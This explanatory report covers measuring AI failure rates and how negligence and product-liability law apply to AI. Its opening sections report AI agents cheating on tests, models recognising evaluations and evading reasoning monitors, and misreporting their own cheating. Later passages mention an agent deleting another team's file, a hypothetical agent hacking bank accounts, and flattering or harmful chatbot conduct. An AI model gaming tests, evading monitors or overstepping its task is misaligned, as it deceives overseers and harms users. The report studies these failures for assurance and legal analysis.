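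| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores is far too large to be chance, but smaller differences may be. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, close to the scores of both GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Testing new scenarios would add more information than rerunning the same 25, which would help only a little because repeated runs of one scenario tend to have the same result.

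A bank choosing an agent could reasonably prefer one from the top of this table, but GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 per cent cheating rate may not hold for the bank's own tasks, because Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to tempt agents and did not draw them from a bank's work. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test questions secret to keep them out of training data.

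Any such rate also depends on detecting the cheating. The AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to search records of its own cyber tests, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. All five models in those tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the researchers asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called the cheating wrong less than half the time, so a model's own account is a poor substitute for a monitor. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, considers both human inspectors and AI judges potentially unreliable, and instead plants known loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This method cannot count cheats that exploit other loopholes.

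#### When the model knows it is a test

A general-purpose model may recognise a test and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is less of a concern for a system that reads patients' scans, because the scans look the same whether or not anyone is running a trial. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document released with the model in November 2026, OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness. The card, as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, also reported that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

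Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and cheats only when it does not recognise one. If testers measure a cheating rate of 1 per cent, the rate in real use would be 10 per cent, because there is no test to recognise. More tests would make the 1 per cent estimate more precise but no closer to the rate in real use. The system card does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves like this, and a model might recognise a test without changing what it does. But OpenAI's good scores would be stronger evidence if the model could not tell when it was under test.

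#### Monitoring after release

Monitoring after release avoids much of this difficulty, because it records what a model does in real work. Estimating a failure rate from it requires a count of uses as well as failures. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, sorted by an AI classifier, and rates 121 of them as severe. Nobody has verified the incidents, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without complaint, so the collection cannot yield a failure rate. Testers can still use it to find kinds of failure they had not thought of and build them into new scenarios.

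A deployer that keeps logs can better estimate the failure rate in actual use. Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks, and reviewers check a random 3,000 and find no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate is probably below 0.1 per cent, which could still mean as many as 1,000 failures among the million. This estimate depends on the sample being random and the reviewers being able to recognise failures. A physician checking Nolla's prescriptions might spot the wrong cream for a rash, but not an allergy that the patient forgot to mention. The larger drawback is that field data arrive only after people have been exposed to the risk.

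### Formal verification and interpretability

Formal verification aims to cover every case, not just a tested sample, by proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Nolla's AI may choose only from a short list of treatments. Engineers could prove that the software around it never sends a pharmacy an order for anything else, whatever the model produces. They would then not need the rule of three to put an upper limit on how often such orders are sent.

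The proof would not show that the AI chose the right treatment for a particular patient. Proofs about a neural network itself are even narrower. Researchers can sometimes prove that small changes to the pixels of a given scan will not change the network's answer, but this becomes much harder as networks grow, and the original answer may be wrong. A more fundamental obstacle is that a proof needs a specification, and nobody has a mathematical definition of a scan that shows a stroke, which is why developers train a model on examples. Kaas and Habli argue that nobody can have infallible knowledge that an AI system is safe. A proof can make one step of a safety case certain, but people still have to judge whether that step matters to patients.

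Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Engineers might use it to find that the stroke system relies partly on a mark that one scanner prints on emergency patients' images. The system could score well at the first hospital because of this mark and fail at the second, where the scanners don't print it. The engineers would then know that the trial results would not carry over, before any patient at the second hospital was harmed.

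Interpretability may also help with evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers can look for internal signals that appear when a model recognises a test, suppress them, and run the test again. If the model then cheats more, the first score made it look better behaved than it is. If it doesn't, the result is mildly reassuring, though the researchers may have missed some signals or disturbed something else. Current methods explain only part of what a large model does, and there is no accepted way to turn their findings into a failure rate. For now, interpretability is more useful for finding reasons to distrust a test result than for replacing the test.

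## How technical practice becomes the standard of care in negligence

No statute specifies how carefully a hospital must check an AI system's reading of a brain scan. If a stroke patient sues the hospital in negligence, the court must decide what reasonable care required. It considers what the hospital could have foreseen, what further precautions would have cost, what similar hospitals do and whether any safety rule applied. Test results and engineering practice bear on all of these. A practice such as having a second radiologist read uncertain scans can therefore become a legal requirement without legislation.

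### Foreseeable harm and the Hand formula

A defendant has to guard only against harm that a reasonable person in its position could have foreseen at the time, though the exact details need not have been foreseeable. The best-known American case concerns the *Anna C*, a barge moored at a crowded New York pier in January 1944. Soon after a tug's crew readjusted its lines, the barge and five others broke loose. A tanker's propeller tore a hole in the *Anna C*, which sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before.

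In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand held that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours and had to bear part of the loss. Barges were constantly moving in and out in the wartime rush, so the owner could expect that someone would eventually handle the lines badly. A hospital can likewise expect that a tired radiologist will sometimes trust a "clear" label too readily, even though it cannot know which patient will be harmed.

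Hand put the owner's duty into algebra. P is the probability of harm, L is the gravity of the injury and B is the burden of adequate precautions. Leaving out the precautions is careless if

B < P × L

Hand used the formula, without putting figures into it, to explain why no fixed rule could determine when a barge needs an attendant. The danger is greater in a storm or a busy harbour, and the burden of keeping an attendant aboard includes his confinement as well as the expense, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison".

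Suppose an American hospital uses the stroke system, and a second reading of uncertain scans would cost $200,000 a year. It would catch 10 of the 40 misses, and each miss has a 0.3 chance of causing a $250,000 injury. The second reading would then prevent expected harm of

10 × 0.3 × $250,000 = $750,000 a year

which is far more than it costs, so omitting it looks careless. If it would catch only two misses, the figure is

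2 × 0.3 × $250,000 = $150,000 a year

and the hospital could reasonably spend the money on something else. Each catch is worth $75,000, so the second reading is worth its cost if it catches at least three strokes a year.

The legal answer therefore depends on a small number that the hospital has to estimate. Suppose a radiologist rereads a year's uncertain scans and finds ten missed strokes. The long-run average could plausibly be from about five to 18 a year, and a second reading would be worth its cost throughout that range. If the radiologist finds two, the average could still be as high as seven, so the result only weakly supports going without second readings. A three-month check that found none would be even weaker evidence, because about one such check in 12 would find nothing even if second readings would catch ten strokes a year on average.

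The patient has to prove carelessness, so missing data can hurt her case. But never counting is risky for the hospital too, because checking is itself a precaution. Suppose the rereading would cost $20,000 and had a one-in-ten chance of showing that second readings would save $550,000 a year more than they cost. The check would be worth $55,000 on average in the first year alone, so skipping it could also be careless.

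Like the British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, the formula tests whether the next precaution is justified, so outperforming radiologists is not enough. But the formula is more lenient. If the second reading made only two catches a year, it would cost a third more than the harm it prevented. The formula would not require it then, but an engineer following the British rule would still want it.

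American jurors seldom do this arithmetic. They usually hear an instruction about reasonable care and weigh the same factors loosely. Experts who can tell them whether a precaution would have caught two strokes or ten still strongly influence the result.

### Industry custom

It is often easier to prove what other organisations do than to estimate costs and probabilities. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, American courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. If nearly every stroke unit had a second radiologist read uncertain scans, the patient could cite that practice as evidence and would hardly need Hand's formula.

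The hospital's argument is weaker if it says that nobody else takes the precaution either. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank the last barge in each tow. The tugs had no proper radio receivers, so their masters missed an evening forecast of strengthening winds. Four other tows had already taken shelter, partly because of that morning's milder forecast. Tug companies customarily left crews to bring their own radios.

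Hand also wrote the Second Circuit's judgment in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but said a whole trade may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts have the final say, because some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The case itself concerned whether the tugs were seaworthy, but later courts have applied the principle widely in negligence cases.

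*The T.J. Hooper* matters for the most capable AI models because so few companies build them. An "industry custom" among these companies may be only the habits of three or four competitors, and under the judgment they cannot excuse a dangerous omission by showing that they all made it. The four tows that took shelter in that case also helped to show what a prudent master would have done. Similarly, if one developer pays for a safety test that its rivals skip, an injured claimant could cite the test as evidence of what a prudent developer would have done, though the rivals might answer that it was experimental or unsuited to their models.

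American courts usually give doctors more latitude by letting the medical profession set its own standard. *Helling v. Carey* (1974), which judges cite alongside *The T.J. Hooper*, is a famous exception. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, but the Washington Supreme Court held that omitting the test was negligent as a matter of law.

### Breach of a safety statute

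Sometimes a legislature has decided which precaution is necessary. Under the American doctrine of negligence per se, a claimant can rely on the defendant's breach of a statute instead of arguing about what was reasonable. The statute must aim to protect people like her from the kind of harm she suffered. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts often treat such a breach as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence.

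If a state law required a doctor to confirm every scan an AI system labels clear, and the hospital skipped that step, the stroke patient could probably establish breach without arguing about costs. She would still have to prove that the omission caused her injury. A law requiring hospitals to keep scans for seven years would not help her in this way, because it is not meant to prevent missed strokes.

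English courts do not treat breach of a statute as negligence in itself. They ask whether Parliament meant to let injured people sue over the breach. If it did not, the breach is at most evidence of carelessness. In both countries, a developer that has obeyed every applicable rule may still have been careless.

### Professional practice in England

English law gives professionals more protection than *The T.J. Hooper* gives tug owners. The main test comes from a 1957 case brought by John Bolam, a psychiatric patient who suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. Doctors disagreed about whether to give relaxant drugs before the treatment, and Bolam had received none. The judge told the jury that the usual standard was that of an ordinary sensible person, the man on top of the Clapham omnibus, but that a different test applied where someone used a special skill (Brooke, 2015, *Patients,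 Doctors and the Law (1963-2003)*). Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors skilled in that field would have accepted the practice as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

Taken alone, this rule would let a profession excuse almost any practice if enough respectable experts defended it. The House of Lords set a limit in *Bolitho* (1997), where experts disagreed about whether a doctor should have put a tube into the airway of Patrick Bolitho, a young boy with severe breathing difficulties. As quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, the Lords held that a doctor can be negligent despite supporting professional opinion if the judge is not satisfied that the opinion is "reasonable or responsible", which requires it to have a logical basis.

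Judges seldom reject expert opinion as illogical, and they did not do so in *Bolitho*. Timms' *Clinical Negligence* explains that one expert thought the risk of complete respiratory failure was too small to justify such an invasive procedure, and the court could not call that view illogical. The Lords did point to earlier cases in which a profession had knowingly run a grave risk because of a gap in its usual practice.

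Suppose half of England's stroke units have a second radiologist read uncertain scans and half do not. Under *Bolam*, a radiologist at a unit without second readings has a good defence. To satisfy *Bolitho*, her experts would need a reason for the practice, perhaps that waiting for a second reading delays treatment. That reason would be hard to sustain if good trials showed that the wait was five minutes and that second readings caught a quarter of the strokes the first reader missed. Technical evidence therefore matters in England too, but the patient has to show that the practice was indefensible, which is harder than showing that another practice was better.

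### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement

The fullest attempt to apply these tests to AI is the Legal Statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026. Six barristers wrote it, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, chairs the Taskforce. The Statement is not law, but English courts followed the Taskforce's earlier conclusions on cryptocurrency and later legislation reflected them, according to *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), published by Fountain Court Chambers, where one of the six barristers practises.

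That record may be a poor guide to the new Statement's influence on individual cases. A court can settle the general question of whether a cryptoasset can be property once, but whether a hospital tested its stroke system enough depends on the hospital, the system and the experts, so a judge who agreed with all 130 pages of the Statement could still need weeks of evidence to decide one claim.

#### Who has to take care

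In the Taskforce's view, the radiologist owes the patient the same duty with or without AI. Whether a developer owes the patient a duty depends on how specialised its product is. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the developer of a scan-reading tool may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. The developer of a general-purpose model underlying the tool is unlikely to owe patients a duty for a use that it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough.

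More surprisingly, the Taskforce thinks an application developer may be more likely to have assumed a duty if it has issued updates to address risks. This seems to reward developers for leaving faults unfixed. A&O Shearman reply that withholding an update is a poor way to avoid liability, because it makes an accident more likely and would itself look careless if a court found a duty anyway.

Developers might also be liable for other people's misuse if they create a "source of danger", for example by releasing a model without suitable safeguards despite knowing what harm it can do. The Taskforce expects such cases to be rare and compares the developer of a general-purpose system to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some customers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubt the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage. Their doubt seems justified because the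 potential loss is higher and the developer's burden of precautions is lower. A knife maker can do little to stop a stabbing, whereas a developer can often monitor how people use its model and refuse dangerous requests.

#### Testing and due diligence

According to the Statement, as quoted in Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, a professional's duty includes ensuring "sufficient testing" to check that a system is "suitable and appropriate for the task envisaged". Professionals should also investigate the system before using it for clients, particularly if it is new or comes from an untested provider, and be able to explain broadly how it works. Anyone who fails to oversee its outputs is likely to be negligent, and oversight may include looking for bias as well as individual errors.

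A hospital that relied on the developer's safety case without checking it against its own scanners and night rota would probably fall short of this standard.

The Taskforce does not say how much testing is enough. It describes reasonable care as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific" (quoted by Clyde & Co) and expects courts to rely on expert evidence and any regulatory guidance. A statistician could explain that a tool that made no errors on 100 scans could still have an error rate of up to about 3 per cent. A stroke doctor would then have to say whether a responsible hospital could accept that rate. Clyde & Co advise clinicians who consult chatbots to record why they used the tool, what they asked it, and why they agreed with its answer for that patient.

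#### Liability for not using AI

In *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Vos, 2026), the Taskforce's chair says the Statement answers three questions, including when professionals will be liable for failing to use AI. The Taskforce's example is a radiologist who does not use a system that is effective at finding tumours. The Taskforce treats AI as one more tool and asks whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank and specialism would have used it. Legal Futures gives the example of a solicitor who fails to advise a client to consider using AI to review a large volume of documents.

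This standard will change as evidence accumulates. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* observes that a tool may be too risky today but hard to ignore once it is reliable, widely adopted and materially better than manual work. After the stroke system's first trial, its improvement over radiologists could have been as small as one fewer miss per 1,000 strokes, so a radiologist could reasonably have waited for more data. If larger trials confirmed 20 fewer misses and most stroke units adopted the system, her experts would find it harder to defend the old method. The court should still judge her by what she could have known when she read the scan. The law firm DAC Beachcroft adds that resources and support vary within professions, which makes a common standard difficult to identify. A small rural hospital may not have been able to afford a system that a teaching hospital considers essential.

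The duty to use AI can also conflict with the duty to oversee it. Suppose the system marks a scan as a stroke, but the radiologist disagrees and sends the patient home. If the system was right, her oversight caused the missed diagnosis. But she could not correct the system's errors if she always deferred to it. Clyde & Co expect *Bolam* to remain the test whether she follows or overrules the system, so she would need experts who could defend her reasons for that decision on that scan. A general belief that doctors or AI systems know best would not be enough.

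### Whether negligence can cope with AI

One objection is that customs in AI are too unsettled to establish what reasonable care requires. Fathom, an American AI policy group, points out that judges and jurors who are not experts decide the standard, and only after someone has been injured. A juror might have to decide whether a company chose the right safety tests ten years earlier, when researchers still disagreed about which tests worked. By then, developers would learn little from the verdict about what to do next. Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry about delay, and add that each American state could develop its own rules.

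Dickinson replies that general legal principles have outlasted many new technologies, while rules written for one technology soon become outdated and tend to favour large companies. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that case-by-case judgment can adapt faster than regulation. *The T.J. Hooper* partly supports them, because the court did not wait for tug owners to agree about radios. But the radio was a simple device with an obvious use. A hospital can compare an AI system with decades of practice by its radiologists, while a company deciding how to test a new kind of agent may have almost no established practice to consult. Fathom's objection is therefore much stronger for frontier developers than for hospitals.

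A developer may also object that harm was unforeseeable because the AI agent found its own way to do a task. According to Whittaker, the Taskforce considers developers and deployers likely to be liable for harm that a system causes by acting autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads the Statement as making developers more likely to be liable the more a system can do without human input.

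Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. In one example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. The developer may not have predicted that particular theft, but it could have foreseen that an agent might pursue a harmless goal by harmful means. Published tests make it harder to argue that a harm was unforeseeable. Gray Swan has already reported an agent deleting another team's file to free up storage, so a company whose agent does the same would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen this. Courts still have some discretion, and van der Merwe and colleagues warn that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair.

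In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a role-playing chatbot contributed to her son's suicide. According to Fathom, the court let a negligence claim proceed on the allegation that the developers knew of the risks when they released the product. Vos thinks English law could reach a similar result if a company marketed chatbot friends to teenagers without taking enough care over how they respond to questions about self-harm. In both cases the alleged fault is the company's decision to release the chatbot with inadequate controls, so the claimant need not show that anyone could have predicted its exact words.

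#### A reasonable person or a reasonable AI

Some scholars would judge the AI system's conduct directly. Ryan Abbott, a law professor who later served in the Taskforce's expert group, proposed this in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). If a supplier could show that its system was safer than a reasonable person, a court would ask whether the system had acted as a reasonable person would, without examining its design. The supplier would be liable if it had not. Abbott intended this as a milder alternative to strict liability that would encourage companies to replace people with safer machines. Once such machines were common, he proposed, both people and machines would be held to the standard of a reasonable computer.

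The human version would make the stroke patient's case easier to prove. She would only have to show that a competent radiologist would have seen her clot, and could ignore the developer's training data and test procedures. But AI systems and people make different mistakes. If radiologists would have caught all 40 strokes that the system missed, its supplier would have to pay for all 40, even though the system caught 60 others that radiologists would have missed.

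The difficulty remains if a court compares the system with other AI systems. Suppose the hospital's system and three rivals each miss 4 per cent of strokes, but on unrelated scans. Of the strokes that the hospital's system missed, 99.5 per cent would be caught by at least two rivals, so almost every miss would look unreasonable even though all four systems were equally good. If they all failed on the same blurred scans, nearly every miss would look reasonable, even if all the developers had neglected blurred scans. A court would need to consider a system's whole record and what its developer could have improved, which again means judging the developer's care.

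A further obstacle in English law is that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be negligent. If an employed radiologist carelessly misses a clot, the hospital is liable for her fault even if its managers did nothing wrong. If an AI system makes the same mistake, there may be no human fault for the hospital to answer for. Mishcon de Reya's *AI & liability* (2026) identifies this as a potential gap in the law. In the January draft that the paper discusses, the Taskforce replies that the carelessness will usually lie in human decisions about designing, testing and deploying the system.

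That reply works when somebody made a careless decision, but it does not help a claimant when everyone took reasonable care and the system still failed. A hospital's non-delegable duty may protect an NHS patient, but a customer injured by a company's AI agent often has no equivalent protection. Clyde & Co expect a negligence claim against a clinician to fail if the clinician reasonably relied on a wrong AI output, and the patient may then have to pursue the developer or supplier.

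## When an AI system counts as a defective product

A patient who cannot prove that anybody was careless may still be able to claim that the stroke system was a defective product. The court would then decide whether the system itself was safe enough. How much this helps her depends on the country, because American, European and British law define both "product" and "defect" differently.

### The American tests

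American courts distinguish a flaw in one item, such as a car that leaves the factory with a loose bolt, from a flaw in the design of every item. Copies of a software version are normally identical, so disputes about AI mostly concern the system's design or the warnings supplied with it.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Jurors can decide without expert testimony that brakes should not fail at low speed. California's Supreme Court limits the test to products whose users know from everyday experience how safe they should be. The test may suit chatbots, because most people have some idea of how a homework assistant should respond to a child who mentions suicide. It may be less suitable for software that detects strokes, because few patients have any expectation about how often it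 misses them on blurred scans.

For more technical products, courts weigh the risks of a design against its benefits. Many states also require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a change that would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. In California, once claimants show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

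Suppose the stroke system's developer could have made it more sensitive, catching ten of the 40 strokes it now misses but raising 500 more false alarms a year. At $75,000 of expected harm per missed stroke, the figure used earlier for the American hospital, the change would prevent $750,000 of harm. If each false alarm costs $200 in doctors' time and occasional needless treatment, the change would cost $100,000, and the original design looks defective. With 5,000 more false alarms, the change would cost $1 million, and the developer could defend the original design.

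This calculation is much the same as Hand's formula, so many lawyers regard liability for defective design as close to negligence. But the patient only has to show that the design was defective, not which of the developer's decisions was careless.

A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning about a foreseeable risk. Suppose the developer knew its system missed 22 per cent of strokes on blurred scans but told hospitals only that it missed 4 per cent overall. The developer could be liable even if nobody could have built a better model. The patient would still have to show that a warning would have changed what happened, perhaps because her hospital would have sent blurred scans to a second reader.

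### Alternative designs for a trained model

A large model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and usually nobody can point to the faulty ones the way an engineer can point to a saw's missing guard. A claimant therefore has to propose a change to something the developer controls.

The easiest change to test is a filter, a separate program that checks what goes into or comes out of the model, because an expert can run it on recorded conversations without altering the model. Suppose 1,000 of ten million conversations involve someone at risk of suicide. A filter that recognises 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would catch 900 and flag about 100,000 others. These false alarms would do little harm if the filter only displayed a helpline number, and the developer would struggle to justify leaving the filter out. They would be a serious objection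 to a filter that called the police.

A different training run is harder to propose as an alternative. The researchers who made the sepsis model safer had to retrain it to test their changes. Few claimants could afford to retrain a frontier model, and a new run might fix one behaviour while making another worse. Fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, costs much less. The best evidence may come from the developer's own experiments, if they show that the developer had already built a safer version and chosen not to release it.

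An older version of a model can serve as evidence of a feasible alternative because it already exists, with test results and a record of actual use. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's model at the time because it flattered users too readily, and restored the previous version. Someone harmed by the update could have cited that previous version as the alternative, though the comparison would still have to include whatever the update did better. A version released after the injury is weaker evidence, because the developer may not have known how to build it in time.

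### The chatbot cases

American courts have begun to apply these rules to chatbots, but the main rulings so far concern which claims may proceed. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. His mother sued, and in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered the defendants' request to dismiss the case before trial. The court therefore assumed that her allegations were true.

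The defendants argued that the app was a service and that its output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Judge Anne Conway was not prepared to call the output speech at that stage. She accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, but Megan Garcia, the boy's mother, had also complained about the app's design. Garcia alleged that it failed to confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters programmed to imitate human mannerisms. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects. She therefore treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

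In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman calls this distinction nonsensical. He argues that designing an app is a form of expression, and that nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what it does. He also argued that an app could not be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment prevented the government from requiring them. That argument weakened in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify users' ages. His broader objection is stronger against complaints about a character's human mannerisms, which are difficult to separate from the words that convey them, than against complaints about missing age checks, which work the same way whatever the character says.

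Judge Conway also allowed a claim for failure to warn, because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers. The judge let a claim proceed against Google as the maker of a component, the underlying model. Goldman worries that such claims could discourage companies from letting others build on their models. In July 2025 the judge refused to allow an early appeal (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026), and the parties later settled. No court decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

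*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. His parents claim that ChatGPT's design was defective and its warnings inadequate, and bring each claim under both strict liability and negligence. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), one of their arguments is that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

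OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It says the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). The repeated referrals suggest that a safeguard was working, but the family could answer that a system able to detect the danger that often should have done more than repeat its advice.

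In February 2026 a judge coordinated the Raine case with others in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order covered twelve cases, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that this ruling concerned the overlap with state cases. Neither judge decided whether ChatGPT was defective.

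States have also sued. In June 2026 Florida alleged that ChatGPT was a dangerous product that had contributed to mass shootings and suicides (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Their main charge is that the company claimed its products were safe without good grounds, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The complaints cite the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, easily bypassed safeguards, and OpenAI's alleged failure to keep a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Iowa adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

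These are all still allegations. A charge of deception differs from a claim of defective design because the state challenges what the company said about the product and does not have to propose a better design. The two can overlap, because a company that advertises a chatbot as suitable for teenagers raises the level of safety an ordinary parent expects from it.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill from US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would settle several of these disputes by statute. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, states and the federal government sue developers in federal court. Its definition of "design" includes training, testing, fine-tuning and the choice of training data. It also includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not avoid a design claim by saying it never intended what the model did.

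A claimant who alleges that the developer designed the system carelessly would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the system's design was manifestly unreasonable. The bill defines an adequate warning as one that a reasonably prudent person would have provided. Developers would not have to warn about open and obvious risks, but courts would presume that a risk was not obvious to anyone under 18.

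A separate provision would make developers strictly liable for a system in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to users, even if the developers had taken all possible care. The bill does not specify whether the claimant would also have to show an alternative design for this claim. If not, strict liability could become the easier claim to bring, and courts would have to decide what "defective" means with little guidance.

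The bill would cover financial and reputational injury, as well as physical harm and mental anguish. This coverage is considerably broader than ordinary American product liability. A customer who lost money through a faulty AI agent could bring a claim even if nobody was hurt.

### The European Union's new directive

The European Union has gone further by replacing its 1985 product liability law with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original cutoff was "after 9 December", which would have left products marketed on the 9th outside both the old and new laws. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap.

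#### Software and defects

The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product. According to its explanatory recitals, this applies whether the customer installs the software or uses it over the internet. A company that develops an AI system, or sells one under its own name, counts as a manufacturer. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

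Information is not a product, which may weaken defect claims about chatbots. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who was injured after following an Austrian newspaper column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer might cite that case, and the injured reader could answer that the advice came from how the software worked. Judge Conway faced a similar problem in Florida, and European courts have yet to resolve it.

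A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, not what the patient hoped for or the developer aimed for. Relevant circumstances include foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and the product's ability to keep learning. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for behaviour that causes harm. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

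The patient does not have to identify an alternative design, but she may still want to, because a feasible improvement is good evidence of what the public can expect. The existence of a better product or a later update does not by itself prove a defect.

#### Disclosure and presumptions

Patients seldom have access to test results or training records. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them. It can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form. For the stroke system, this might be a table of misses by scan quality instead of raw logs.

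The patient normally has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. Article 10 creates several presumptions, which require the court to accept a point unless the developer disproves it.

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose evidence as required | The system was defective |
| The system broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent her kind of injury | The system was defective |
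| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused her injury | The system was defective |
| The system was defective, and such a defect typically causes her kind of injury | The defect caused her injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or its link to the injury is likely | Whichever of these is too difficult to prove, or both |

A missed stroke is probably not an obvious malfunction, since even a good system misses some, but attaching one patient's result to another patient's scan would be.

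The last presumption could matter most for AI. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of difficulty. Under them, a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too hard, but she must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. Requiring only likelihood is a substantial concession in countries whose courts usually demand a high degree of probability. It may help less in Ireland, where claimants already need to show only that something is more likely than not.

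#### Updates and the limits of knowledge

Article 11 gives manufacturers a defence if the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant, so it could not use this defence if researchers had published a test that exposed the weakness, even if it had never run the test.

A manufacturer can also usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. That defence is unavailable if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product remains within the manufacturer's control. A developer that can still send updates retains control, and it cannot use the state-of-knowledge defence if the defect became discoverable during that period. The Directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but a developer that ignores a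 danger it could fix remotely risks liability. The Directive therefore avoids the disincentive to update that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view of negligence may create.

Updates can also bring old software under the new law. A hospital's stroke system installed in 2025 would ordinarily fall under the 1985 rules. But if a 2027 update substantially modified it, for example by extending it to children's scans and creating risks not foreseen in the original risk assessment, the updated system would count as a new product.

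#### Losses outside the directive

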